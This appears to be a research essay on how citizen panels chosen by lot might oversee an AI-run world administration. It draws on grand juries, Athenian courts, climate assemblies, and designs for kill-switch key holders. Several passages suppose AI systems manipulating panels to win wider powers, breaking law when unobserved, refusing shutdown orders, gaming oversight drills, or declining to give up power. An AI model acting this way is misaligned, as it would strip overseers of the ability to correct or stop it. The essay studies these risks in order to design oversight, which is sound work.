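A duty to reply works best when somebody else has real power over the body that must reply. Rost gives the example of the European Commission, which has to review a draft law if national parliaments with at least a third of the votes object within eight weeks, but can then keep the draft unchanged. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because it lacked support in the Council, where national governments vote. A world administration that needed nobody's approval could reply to objections without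 changing anything.

### California's civil grand juries

Each of California's 58 counties has a civil grand jury, a panel chosen partly by lot that investigates local government and can compel a reply. Adeleye, Oakes and Killingley (2020) describe the selection process in *California's Civil Grand Juries and Prison Conditions 2007–2017*. Residents volunteer, a judge draws up a shortlist considering skills and geography, and a lottery picks the jury from it. Most juries have 19 members, or 23 in the largest counties. They serve for a year, and in Orange County the work usually takes four or five days a week. Few working people can spare that much time. Over ten years, 221 of Los Angeles County's 230 jurors were older than 55.

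The juries choose what to investigate. They can examine public records, issue subpoenas, take evidence under oath and hire experts. They must also inquire into the condition and management of the public prisons in their county, which they can enter on reasonable notice.

Elected officials and heads of agencies must respond to a California civil grand jury's report within 60 days, and the governing bodies of public agencies within 90. Failing to respond breaks the law, according to El Dorado County's *Reports and Responses*, but the law doesn't require them to follow the jury's recommendations. The rules reproduced by Santa Cruz County let an agency reply that it has carried out a recommendation, that it will do so by a stated date, or that the matter needs further study. Siskiyou County's *Civil Grand Jury Reports* describes the jury's ultimate power as winning public support for its reports.

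Agencies nearly always reply to civil grand juries. The Monterey County Civil Grand Jury of 2023–24 found that everyone required to respond had done so since 2018. The Mendocino County Civil Grand Jury identified six replies, all from one body, that fell short of the legal requirements, and asked that body to revise them.

It is harder to find out what agencies do after they reply. The Marin County jury's 2021–2022 reports made 16 recommendations to 31 agencies. The county reviewed the responses and found that in 54 percent of them, the agency said it had carried out the recommendation or would do so. In another 32 percent, the agency promised to consider it further. These figures combine finished work with promises, and the law does not require agencies to report later on whether they kept those promises. Some juries check for themselves. Santa Cruz County's jury has followed up on past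 promises in most years of the past decade, with mixed results, according to the local news site Lookout.

Adeleye and colleagues tested whether juries notice serious problems by comparing 150 annual jury reports from 15 counties with 25 lawsuits over jail conditions, to see whether the juries had warned of the problems beforehand. Some juries had inspected carefully and criticised officials sharply, while others had praised failing jails. Jurors rarely showed in their reports that they knew of lawsuits against the jails they were inspecting.

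The juries complained most often about dilapidated, overcrowded and understaffed jails. Wardens often pointed out these faults themselves, and Adeleye and colleagues suspect that the wardens welcomed the criticism because it supported their requests for money. An AI system could use a panel in the same way by leading its members to conclude that the system needed more sensors or wider powers.

A California grand jury also depends on the government it investigates. The county pays its expenses, and the lawyers who can advise it include the county's own. In a judicial institute's survey of those lawyers for a 2002 report, 35 percent of respondents thought jurors' interviewing and report-writing skills were inadequate. Officials can also resist. In Riverside County, a city attorney refused to sign a grand jury's secrecy agreement and later asked a court to cancel its subpoenas against city commissioners.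 The jury responded by recommending that his office review the grand jury's responsibilities.

### A tribunate with a veto

The political theorist John McCormick has sketched a much stronger body for the United States. His People's Tribunate, which he described to Jubb and White in *Can democrats learn from Machiavelli?*, is named after an office in ancient Rome that was closed to the city's wealthiest and most prominent citizens. Its 51 members would be chosen by a lottery that excluded the rich, and would serve for one year. Career office-holders would also be ineligible, according to *Adrian Vermeule Reviews John P. McCormick's "Machiavellian Democracy"*.

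During its year, the Tribunate could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. It could also call one national referendum, whose result would have the force of law, and start impeachment proceedings against one federal official from each branch. The veto would need nobody's approval, though it would still depend on officials treating the vetoed measure as void. Impeachment would need much more cooperation, because the Tribunate could only start the proceedings.

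*Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), a blog post with the same title as McCormick's book, objects that amateurs would not know which experts to consult. It also asks whether a political system already prone to gridlock needs another veto.

One veto a year would barely constrain an automated administration. In the earlier example of 10,000 water decisions a year, 1 percent of them unlawful, the panel could cancel one unlawful decision and would have to leave the other 99 in force. The administration could then replace the cancelled 20 percent cut with one of 19 percent. A veto would do more if it also cancelled every decision based on the same faulty rule or model and stopped the administration from issuing a near copy. But a quota does limit the damage a mistaken panel can do.

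Other political theorists have suggested that trade unions and labour parties could do the Tribunate's job. McCormick agrees that they have done so in the past, and says the free press has too. But he thinks organised labour and the media have lost much of their strength. Automation would weaken unions further, because a strike has little effect on an employer that no longer needs workers.

### What stood behind an Athenian verdict

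An Athenian jury could rely on other citizens to carry out its verdict. Eleven officials, chosen by lot, ran the city's prison and oversaw executions, and citizens fought in the infantry and rowed in the fleet. An official who defied a court would have needed many of these men to side with him against jurors much like themselves. In a chapter quoted in *McCormick* (2017), McCormick credits the hoplites, ancient Greek heavy infantry, with founding institutions that gave the majority final authority over laws.

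The oligarchy of the Thirty could override Athens's laws because it had disarmed most citizens and had Spartan soldiers who did not answer to the citizens. An administration with automated police would permanently have a force that did not answer to citizens, and nobody could persuade that force to change sides.

Control of payments and logistics matters as much as control of the police. Suppose the panel orders a water supply restored and the people who run the canals agree. The administration could stop their pay, delay spare parts or send fuel elsewhere, all without using force. The panel would need its own funds and supplies to keep the canal gates open.

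### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that citizens influence governments not only through elections but also because states have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even dictators need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the regime fall.

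AI could remove a government's dependence on its citizens while making the government more powerful. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. If they also ran the security forces, fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order, and the government might predict and prevent protests. This could happen without AI systems plotting against anyone, because each step could look like a way to save money or improve a service.

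*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that elections and oversight boards might survive but lose real control over the AI systems that carry out policy. The same could happen to a citizen panel, which might continue to meet regularly but have no effect on public services such as the water supply.

The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues that such states have little reason to look after their people. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries suggest that a state with little need for its citizens' taxes can provide for them fairly well while giving them little political power. A government could therefore keep people comfortable and still ignore their panel.

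Sharing out the wealth that AI creates would not restore people's leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a government that once depended on its citizens' taxes would instead have economic power over them if it paid everyone an income. A panel member whose whole income came from the administration would have a strong reason to be careful about opposing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, governments might still need people for repairs, inspections and policing. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it is less reassuring for a panel, because an administration that already runs on AI has made much of the transition away from relying on people.

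*Gradual Disempowerment* names competition between states as a major reason to automate, because a country that kept people in important jobs could fall behind its rivals. A world administration would have no rivals, so it could keep people at the canal gates, in the data centres and in the police, even if machines were cheaper. The constitution would have to protect these jobs, because the pressure to save money would remain.

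### Building obedience into the systems

The main reply to the loss of human leverage is to design AI systems that obey lawful orders without anyone having to force them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require this of AI agents in government and other high-stakes work. An agent would serve its superiors but refuse illegal orders, as an honest official should. Earlier legal scholars often imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI systems can now read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

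They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their superiors into trouble. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner the medicine that would save his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but an AI warden would not count as a person he could sue, and in a state with strong legal immunity he might have no remedy.

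A court can order an agency to stop its AI system from breaking the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that an AI "henchman" would still break the law to help its superiors whenever it could do so without getting them caught. The same problem applies to the panel's orders, so the panel can rely on them only if the administration's systems treat them as binding even when nobody is watching.

O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless tests showed that they followed the law rigorously. They are wary of banning AI from government altogether, partly because AI may be needed to monitor other AI systems and partly because foreign competitors might use it anyway. A world administration would have no foreign competitors, so it would have less reason to use systems that might not follow the law.

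Even a system that obeyed every law could do harm if the law had gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging when AI systems do so at superhuman speed or scale. One official who answers a letter a day late does little harm, but an administration that replied on the last permitted day at every stage of every complaint from the basin could delay a case past the end of the growing season without missing a deadline.

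The research is at an early stage. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the technology as only "plausibly desirable".

Following the law can conflict with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Suppose the panel orders a halt to the water cut, and the AI system concludes that the panel has exceeded its legal powers. A system built only to follow the law might refuse, and would then be deciding for itself whether the panel could stop it. It would be safer for the system to obey any authenticated order to stop and let a court or another panel decide later whether the order was lawful. The system would still refuse unlawful orders to act, such as an order to cut off a rival town.

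Rost doubts that anyone can yet guarantee corrigibility in a system far more capable than people. Such a system might accept correction because it valued doing so, but that would require a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its design might make resistance impossible however capable it was, but nobody has shown how to do this. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superior system people wanted to put in charge. Rost also allows that a system might decide to remain correctable because keeping people's trust would help it govern.

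Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, an official with full emergency powers for up to six months. In 458 BCE Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the office worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. A highly capable AI system might have no such reasons to give up power.

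This makes the people who build and test the AI systems, rather than the panel, responsible for ensuring that the administration obeys. Suppose a panel correctly identifies 90 percent of unlawful decisions but the administration obeys only half of its orders. The panel then corrects 45 percent of unlawful decisions. Identifying every unlawful decision would raise that to 50 percent, while getting the administration to obey 90 percent of orders would raise it to 81 percent. A panel is most useful for overseeing systems that accept orders but make mistakes, or that someone is using for private ends, and can do little about a system that resists orders.

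### Who could switch it off

Designers could also give people the physical means to stop the administration, such as control over the data centres' power supply or the codes AI systems need to send instructions. A single person with this control would be easy to threaten or bribe, so several people in different regions should hold separate keys.

Suppose there are nine holders, and each has a 20 percent chance of being unreachable or under the administration's control when a shutdown is needed. They could stop the administration only 13 percent of the time if all nine had to agree, but 98 percent of the time if any five were enough. Letting any one of them act alone would make a needed shutdown almost certain, but it would also make misuse more likely. If each holder had a 20 percent chance of trying to stop the administration for a bad reason, at least one would try 87 percent of the time,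 while five or more would try only 2 percent of the time.

These figures apply only if the holders act independently. An administration that housed, paid and advised all nine could influence them all at once. The holders should therefore depend on different employers and communities, and some could be chosen by lot.

The administration's authority could also expire every month unless five holders renewed it. The disappearance of holders would then weaken the administration rather than protect it. But expiry would matter only if the machines actually stopped. People would have to guard and inspect the switches, and the administration must not be able to secretly build a replacement data centre.

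### Obedience that the administration could withdraw

An administration that obeyed every panel for fifty years only because it preferred to would still fail Pettit's standard of non-domination, since people would depend on its goodwill. Rost applies this standard to overrides, arguing that a formal right to overrule the administration is not enough if people cannot use it in practice.

The panel would come closer to meeting Pettit's standard if people could enforce its orders without the administration's help. Built-in obedience would be a stronger safeguard if people could test it, repair it and refuse to use any system that lacked it. The panel could test it with drills, ordering harmless pauses at random times and measuring how quickly each system complied, although a system that recognised a drill might behave differently in a real dispute.

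The key holders could also dominate everyone else. Rost explains that Pettit requires citizens to share equally in control over those in power. Nine people who could stop hospitals and water supplies would have far more than an equal share. They would need limits too, such as a rule that they may use their keys only after a panel has voted. A panel chosen by lot gives everyone the same chance of taking part in that vote, but most people would never be drawn.

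### Why people outside the panel should accept its verdict

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who were not selected for a panel have no reason to defer to those who were. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she calls deference politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made after considering the relevant information. A voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense, and Lafont thinks citizens who must accept the decisions of a random sample are in the same position.

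Lafont thinks that agreeing to the arrangement beforehand would not solve the problem, because citizens who let a dictator decide everything do not live in a democracy, even if they can later change their minds. In an interview quoted in *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), she adds that people outside a panel have no formal means of holding its members to account or shaping its agenda.

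Landemore replies that a panel need not exclude everyone else, an argument she develops in her 2020 book *Open Democracy*. She wants to put ordinary citizens at the centre of government, as Jane Mansbridge explains in the introduction to a symposium on the book. People outside the panel would keep the right to propose laws and demand a referendum, and everyone would have an equal chance of serving. These rights answer part of Lafont's objection, because they let outsiders change a decision as well as consent to the system that produced it.

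*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests another remedy, pairing the panel with an elected chamber that examines the same laws in public. But a world administration might have no elected chamber. A worldwide referendum would be far too slow for the basin's complaint, and the basin's million people would have almost no influence on the result.

Lafont's objection is strongest against panels that make law, where members choose between competing values. The basin's panel has a narrower job. If the law clearly forbids giving the industrial zone priority, people who know the law and can read the evidence have some reason to expect the panel to reach the same verdict they would. They have much less reason to expect this if the panel has to decide whether a cut was "reasonable".

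The objection also matters in practice, because the panel needs the help of canal workers and key holders, most of whom will not have been drawn. If they see the panel's members as 101 strangers with no claim on their loyalty, they may side with an administration that has kept the taps running for years. A published verdict with reasons, a recorded dissent and a right of appeal would give them grounds to act on the panel's decision.

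### When the panel stops the wrong thing

An administration that always obeyed the panel would obey it even when the panel was mistaken. If the 20 percent cut was lawful and necessary, restoring the basin's water could leave a city without any. A mistaken shutdown of the whole administration could interrupt food deliveries, hospital supplies and wages across the world.

The panel should therefore need more confidence for some orders than for others. Let *S* be the cost of stopping a sound decision and *H* the cost of leaving a harmful one in force. If the panel thinks the decision is harmful with probability *p*, stopping it does more good than harm on average when

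*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*).

Suppose a week's pause would do the towns 1 unit of harm if the cut was lawful, and a week's delay in stopping the cut would do the farmers 4 units of harm if it was not. The panel should order the pause if it thinks the cut is more than 20 percent likely to be unlawful. If shutting down the whole administration would do 99 times as much harm as it might prevent, the panel should be 99 percent sure before ordering it. But if waiting could mean losing control of the administration for good, the harm from waiting would be enormous, and a much smaller suspicion would justify a shutdown.

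Requiring a supermajority makes wrongful stoppages rarer but can leave a dangerous system running. Suppose each of 101 members has a 45 percent chance of voting to stop a sound system and a 60 percent chance of voting to stop a dangerous one, and members vote independently. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Sound systems stopped | Dangerous systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One panel, simple majority | 16 percent | 98 percent |
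| One panel, three-fifths | 0.1 percent | 51 percent |
| One panel, two-thirds | almost none | 8 percent |
| Two panels, simple majority in each | 2 percent | 96 percent |

With these members, a second panel works much better than a two-thirds rule. But if both panels relied on the same misleading dossier, the second would probably repeat the first one's mistake, so it should collect its own evidence and hear different advocates. Athens had a version of this safeguard, since its courts could overturn the Council's sentences.

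Waiting for a second hearing before acting would give a dangerous administration time to threaten panel members, move its systems or get hold of the keys. To avoid this delay, the first panel could order a short, immediate suspension by simple majority and leave permanent removal to a second panel. The suspension would end after, say, 14 days unless the second panel extended it, so that one panel's mistake could not last indefinitely. The first panel should not be able to get around this limit by ordering repeated suspensions.

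During a suspension, the AI systems could stop making new decisions while water, food and wages continued on the last schedule a panel had approved. People or simple software would have to run that schedule without the administration's help, and practise doing so every year. Without a working substitute, the administration could defeat almost any shutdown order by truthfully pointing out how many people would go without water.

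## What panels have done so far, and at what scale

A panel that could suspend a world administration would need far more power than modern governments have given to citizens chosen by lot. Most panels have advised a town or region on a single topic and then disbanded. The global climate assemblies of 2021 and 2026 drew members from around the world, and several panels have discussed AI, but all of these only gave advice.

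### Hundreds of panels, few of them permanent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of panels that public authorities have convened. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 panels in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants, or about 112 per panel. The busiest year was 2021, with 62 panels. Of the 148 held from 2021 to 2023, 70 percent were local or regional and 41 percent dealt with the environment.

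The full database, which includes a few countries outside the OECD, contained 733 cases by 2023, according to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*. An earlier version, described by Ieva Česnulaitytė, had 289 cases up to 2019. The increase exaggerates the growth in panels, because only about a third of the 444 additional cases date from 2021 to 2023. Many of the others must be older panels that the OECD found later.

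The OECD's database probably still misses many panels. Mehr Demokratie's *2025 review* (2026) reports that 76 panels began or finished in Germany alone in 2022, more than the OECD found across 28 countries in the busiest year it recorded. The review may also have used a looser definition of a panel than the OECD did.

Few panels have a legal or customary basis for meeting again. The OECD counted 22 that did in 2020 and 41 in 2023, about 6 percent of the panels in its database, and most of these were local or regional. Even a permanent panel may have little power. Ostbelgien's, for example, can require parliament to respond to its recommendations but not to adopt them.

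The OECD's database collects cases in which citizens learn about an issue, deliberate and make policy recommendations. It is good evidence that governments find panels useful as advisers. It provides almost no evidence about panels as overseers, because it would not include a jury that gave binding verdicts on officials' conduct.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis was the first attempt to draw a citizens' assembly from the whole world. Civil society groups organised it around COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference. They asked 100 people how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively, and the members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*.

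To draw the members, an algorithm first picked 100 points on a map, favouring densely populated areas but limiting the share of the largest countries. China and India received 18 points each, and the rest fell in 47 other countries. No point fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most affected by climate change. A local organisation near each point, called a community host, then looked for four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. A second lottery chose the members from the resulting pool of 675, with quotas for traits such as age, gender, education and views on climate change.

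Community hosts were the weakest part of the recruitment process. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, but some hosts recruited friends, former colleagues or relatives of acquaintances. Many had good reasons. Lockdowns prevented them from knocking on doors, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to recruit people in the street.

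These shortcuts did little obvious harm to an advisory assembly, though they favoured people with connections to campaign groups. They would be much more serious on a panel overseeing a world administration. Whoever controls a host can choose every candidate from that location, so the second lottery cannot produce an independent member. An administration that controlled 51 of the 100 hosts could be sure of a majority even if both lotteries were fair.

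Curato and colleagues surveyed members before, during and after the assembly, held 48 interviews with members, staff and advisers, and analysed the arguments in small-group discussions. At recruitment, 32 percent of members did not think climate change was a global crisis and another 8 percent were unsure. But in the discussions that the researchers analysed, nobody denied climate change or argued that the capitalist growth model had to be abandoned. Most members wanted faster and fairer action within existing political and economic systems.

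The choice of experts may explain part of this. An advisory committee had given priority to measures possible within five years, which left little room for more radical ideas. Members who doubted that there was a crisis may also have changed their minds or kept quiet. Whatever the reason, the debate did not include the views of the sceptics whom the quota for opinions had brought onto the panel.

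Members learned a lot but argued less than the organisers had hoped. Many described the assembly as a class, with the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. Experts had recorded their evidence in advance, so members had little chance to question them. A panel judging an administration would need to argue more, because its main task would be to challenge what it was told.

Language made discussion harder. The common language was English, and members who did not speak it relied on translators of uneven quality. Some members also had poor internet connections, power cuts or little free time. Curato and colleagues conclude that better design can ease these problems but cannot remove all of them.

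Curato and colleagues found that the assembly struggled to shape negotiations at COP26, though they credit it with drawing attention to a new way of making global decisions and inspiring some members to act on climate change. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner, so their assessment was not entirely independent. They also chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so the interviews provide less evidence about how the assembly worked for everyone else.

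### The assembly of 2026

Unlike the first assembly, a successor had the support of a government presiding over the climate talks. In November 2025 Brazil, which was hosting COP30, launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect local assemblies around the world to a permanent global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) announced that ordinary people would have a direct, formal role in shaping climate policy.

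Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that the organisers first ran a lottery of locations, which set maximum quotas for countries and UN regions, required at least 60 countries, and slightly favoured places most vulnerable to climate change. Community hosts then found five to ten candidates near each selected location, and an algorithm chose 105 members from among them. The members met online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. The total of 42 hours was about 40 percent less than in 2021.

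The members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 percent support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). One was for governments to reserve at least three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the assembly, equivalent to about 30 members changing their position.

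Rich Wilson, who wrote the article, works for the Iswe Foundation, which helped to build the assembly. He takes the shift as proof that people can reach such conclusions when they have time and evidence. The shift does show that members were willing to change their minds. But without a similar group that heard different speakers, or none, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the evidence rather than from the choice of speakers or pressure to agree.

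Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers shared the results with policymakers and journalists during London Climate Action Week in June. They had also planned a "journey" from COP30 to COP31 in Antalya. But COP31 became the longest UN climate conference in history and ended in November without agreement on its main text, according to *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026). Governments were divided over fossil fuels, climate finance and the transition to a greener economy, so there was no agreed main text that could have included the 22 calls to action.

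A world administration might adopt the same recommendations more easily, since it wouldn't have to wait for nearly 200 governments. It could also reject them just as easily, and no other government could adopt them instead.

### Panels in the European Union

The European Union has made transnational panels more routine than the UN has. Since 2022 the European Commission has convened panels of about 150 randomly selected people from the member states, usually for three weekends, before proposing certain policies. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assemblies worldwide* lists recent panels on the EU budget, fairness between generations, crisis preparedness and democratic resilience. The Commission chooses the topic and decides what to do with the recommendations.

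These panels have handled language better than the Global Assembly did, because professional interpreters let members speak any of the EU's 24 official languages. Interpreting directly between every pair of languages would require 552 combinations of speaker's and listener's language. Routing everything through English reduces that to 46, but any mistake in the English version is then repeated in the other languages. A world panel would have to cover many more languages. AI translation would be cheap enough to help, but it is less reliable for languages with little written material.

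### What panels on AI have discussed

Panels on AI have ranged from a few dozen people to several thousand. In 2023 the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence brought together about 40 Americans online. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how Europe should deal with AI. Both panels produced recommendations.

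Meta, which owns Facebook, has run much larger "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in 2022, and about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots in 2023. The Stanford lab has since held forums on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

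These forums use deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. Comparing their answers with those of people who took the surveys without deliberating gives better evidence on changes of opinion than the 2026 global assembly could. But participants do not write a joint verdict, and the company decides what to do about their answers, so even a large change of opinion might not affect any product.

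In Snohomish County, Washington, a panel discussed how its local government should use AI. The idea followed news reports that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer emails, write speeches and draft policy. The organisers sent 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 invitations through social services and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The panel met for about 40 hours over three weekends in spring 2026, and each member received 500 dollars.

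New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* and National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* give the size of the Snohomish County panel as 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, gives 29. The voting figures fit the smaller number. One proposal received 79 percent, which is 23 votes out of 29 but is not possible with 40 people voting. If 40 people started and 29 finished, the panel lost more than a quarter of its members.

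The members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80 percent of the vote to pass. They approved 35, including that people should always make the final decisions, that staff should disclose the use of AI in emails to residents, and that residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, without replacing whole departments or types of job, failed with 79 percent, which is one vote short if 29 people voted.

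One small group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time. Others thought 5 percent would be a better limit. Lay people can reasonably decide how much risk is acceptable, but measuring the error rate is a separate job. The randomly selected members wanted to give that job to a new, permanent oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees, which would also classify systems by risk and work out how to audit them.

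The panel also had trouble with its agenda and its evidence. Members who wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres felt that the facilitators kept steering them away from the subject. They wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, and the facilitators agreed to add these as an appendix. No county employees spoke to the panel, because the county executive wanted to protect the panel's independence, but several members wanted to question the people whose work they were writing rules for. An overseeing panel could not be kept apart from the administration in this way, since it would have to examine the administration's conduct.

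KNKX's evidence that opinions changed comes from interviews. A software engineer who had stressed efficiency began to give more weight to social effects, and a woman who had hoped to stop the county's use of AI came to see its value for translation. FIDE North America, which advised on the design, was also due to evaluate the process, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. The county council had promised beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, but it was free to reject all of them. Assembly members presented their report in July.

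### The campaign for a citizens' track on AI

Some of the people behind the global climate assemblies want to do for AI what Brazil's Citizens' Track was meant to do for climate policy. In a white paper co-written by Wilson and summarised by Davies in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, they ask the leaders of international AI talks to create "docking points" where those leaders would consider the results of public deliberation. They also ask funders to pay for local and transnational assemblies.

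The campaign focused on the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It made a written submission beforehand. Connected by Data's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (2026) records a session with a dozen organisers at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Campaigners also ran a booth at a nearby AI exhibition. At a separate event, 180 participants worked on designing a citizens' track, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

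The campaign has won supporters and a hearing, but no formal role for citizens in the talks. The Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as gaps between countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation among governments and other groups. It does not include a citizens' track among them. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

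Meanwhile the campaign has turned to preparatory work. The website Citizens' Track on AI lists about 30 supporting organisations and announced workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The climate campaign moved faster once the government presiding over the talks adopted the idea, and the AI campaign may need a similar sponsor.

The global assemblies don't show that participation makes governance harder to capture, though the white paper says the evidence for this is clear. Governments could ignore the assemblies' advice, so hardly anyone had a strong reason to capture them.

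### Which lessons carry over

The best-supported lesson is that ordinary people from very different countries can work together on a complicated subject if someone pays them, translates for them and keeps them connected. That should hold for an overseeing panel, since a farmer who can discuss food policy with strangers on three continents could probably discuss whether an administration broke a clear rule.

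The faults in these assemblies would probably also appear in panels overseeing a world administration, and some would get worse. Well-meaning organisers narrowed the debate through their choice of experts, kept members to a set agenda and let hosts recruit their friends. An administration defending its own decisions could do all of this on purpose.

High levels of agreement are less likely to carry over. Members can soften a recommendation until nearly everyone accepts it, and nobody loses anything if the sponsor ignores it. A verdict on the farming basin's water has a winner and a loser, and no wording can satisfy both. The 85 percent support for every call to action in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how divided a panel would be over a water cut.

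These cases also don't show how members would behave under pressure. Snohomish County had no reason to threaten 29 people whose advice it could decline. A panel that could shut off an administration's systems would be a much more valuable target. The best evidence on this problem still comes from Athens and from modern criminal juries, which need protection from bribery and threats because their verdicts are binding.

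### How many panels a world administration would need

Even if panels worked perfectly, there might be too few people to staff them. Suppose the administration makes one decision a day about each of 8 billion people, such as a payment, a permit or a share of water, and panels review one decision in a million. The administration would make 2.92 trillion decisions a year, and panels would have to hear 2.92 million cases.

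Suppose also that each panel has 500 members, like a large Athenian court, and sits 200 days a year. If each panel heard one case a day, 14,600 panels would have to sit at the same time. If each case took six days, roughly as long as the 42 hours of the 2026 global assembly, the number would rise to 87,600.

The table compares these results with an administration that makes only one decision a year about each person. It assumes 6 billion eligible adults, 50 years of eligibility for each, and six-day terms of service.

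| Decisions about each person | Time per case | Panels sitting at once | Members sitting at once | Lifetime chance of serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | One day | 40 | 20,000 | 0.6 percent |
| One a year | Six days | 240 | 120,000 | 3 percent |
| One a day | One day | 14,600 | 7.3 million | 87 percent |
| One a day | Six days | 87,600 | 43.8 million | Nearly 100 percent |

In the third row, panels would have about 90 times as many members at once as the OECD counted in 45 years. Each person would still serve only about 12 days in a lifetime. In the last row, each would serve 73 days, which some Athenian jurors may have served in a single year. At Snohomish County's rate of 500 dollars for three weekends, members' pay in the third row would total about 120 billion dollars a year. Staff and translation could cost far more. The French climate convention, with 150 members, had a budget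 of more than 5 million euros.

All this work would leave 999,999 decisions in every million unreviewed. If each decision is separate, checks this rare would probably not deter wrongdoing, although supporters could point out that tax audits do so without covering everything. An official who gained 1,000 dollars from an unlawful decision and faced a one-in-a-million chance of review would be deterred only by a penalty of more than a billion dollars.

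The reply is stronger when many decisions share a cause, as they often would in an automated administration. If a faulty rule affected 3 million decisions, panels would have a 95 percent chance of reviewing at least one of them. If the administration made a separate decision each day about the water of each of the basin's million residents, the unlawful cut would probably come before a panel within three days. But if it recorded the whole cut as a single decision, the chance of review would be one in a million. The constitution would therefore have to define what counts as a decision, and give decisions that affect many people a much higher chance of review. A panel that found one unlawful case would also need the power to trace the rule behind it.

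Random checks can also measure how often the administration breaks the law. The precision of that measurement depends much more on the number of checks than on the share of decisions checked. If panels reviewed 300 randomly chosen cases worldwide and correctly found all of them lawful, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all decisions were unlawful. Two panels hearing one case a day could review that many in a year.

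The worldwide average could be good despite serious abuse in one region. The basin's residents make up about 1 in 8,000 of the world's people, so a sample of 300 cases would probably include none of them. Giving every million people their own sample of 300 would take 2.4 million cases a year and 12,000 panels, nearly as many as in the third row of the table. A less demanding plan would combine a small worldwide sample with extra checks where residents complain or independent measurements look wrong.

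Supporters could also point out that panels can work in parallel. Athens ran several courts on the same day, and Germany has had dozens of panels in a year. Recruiting members for thousands of panels looks possible, but staffing them would be harder. The Global Assembly divided its members into groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. With groups of five, a panel of 500 would need 200 such staff, and 14,600 panels would need 2.9 million. The administration would have an incentive to supply AI facilitators instead. Athenian courts didn't need facilitators because jurors voted without discussion, which may be the only practical way to run panels on this scale.

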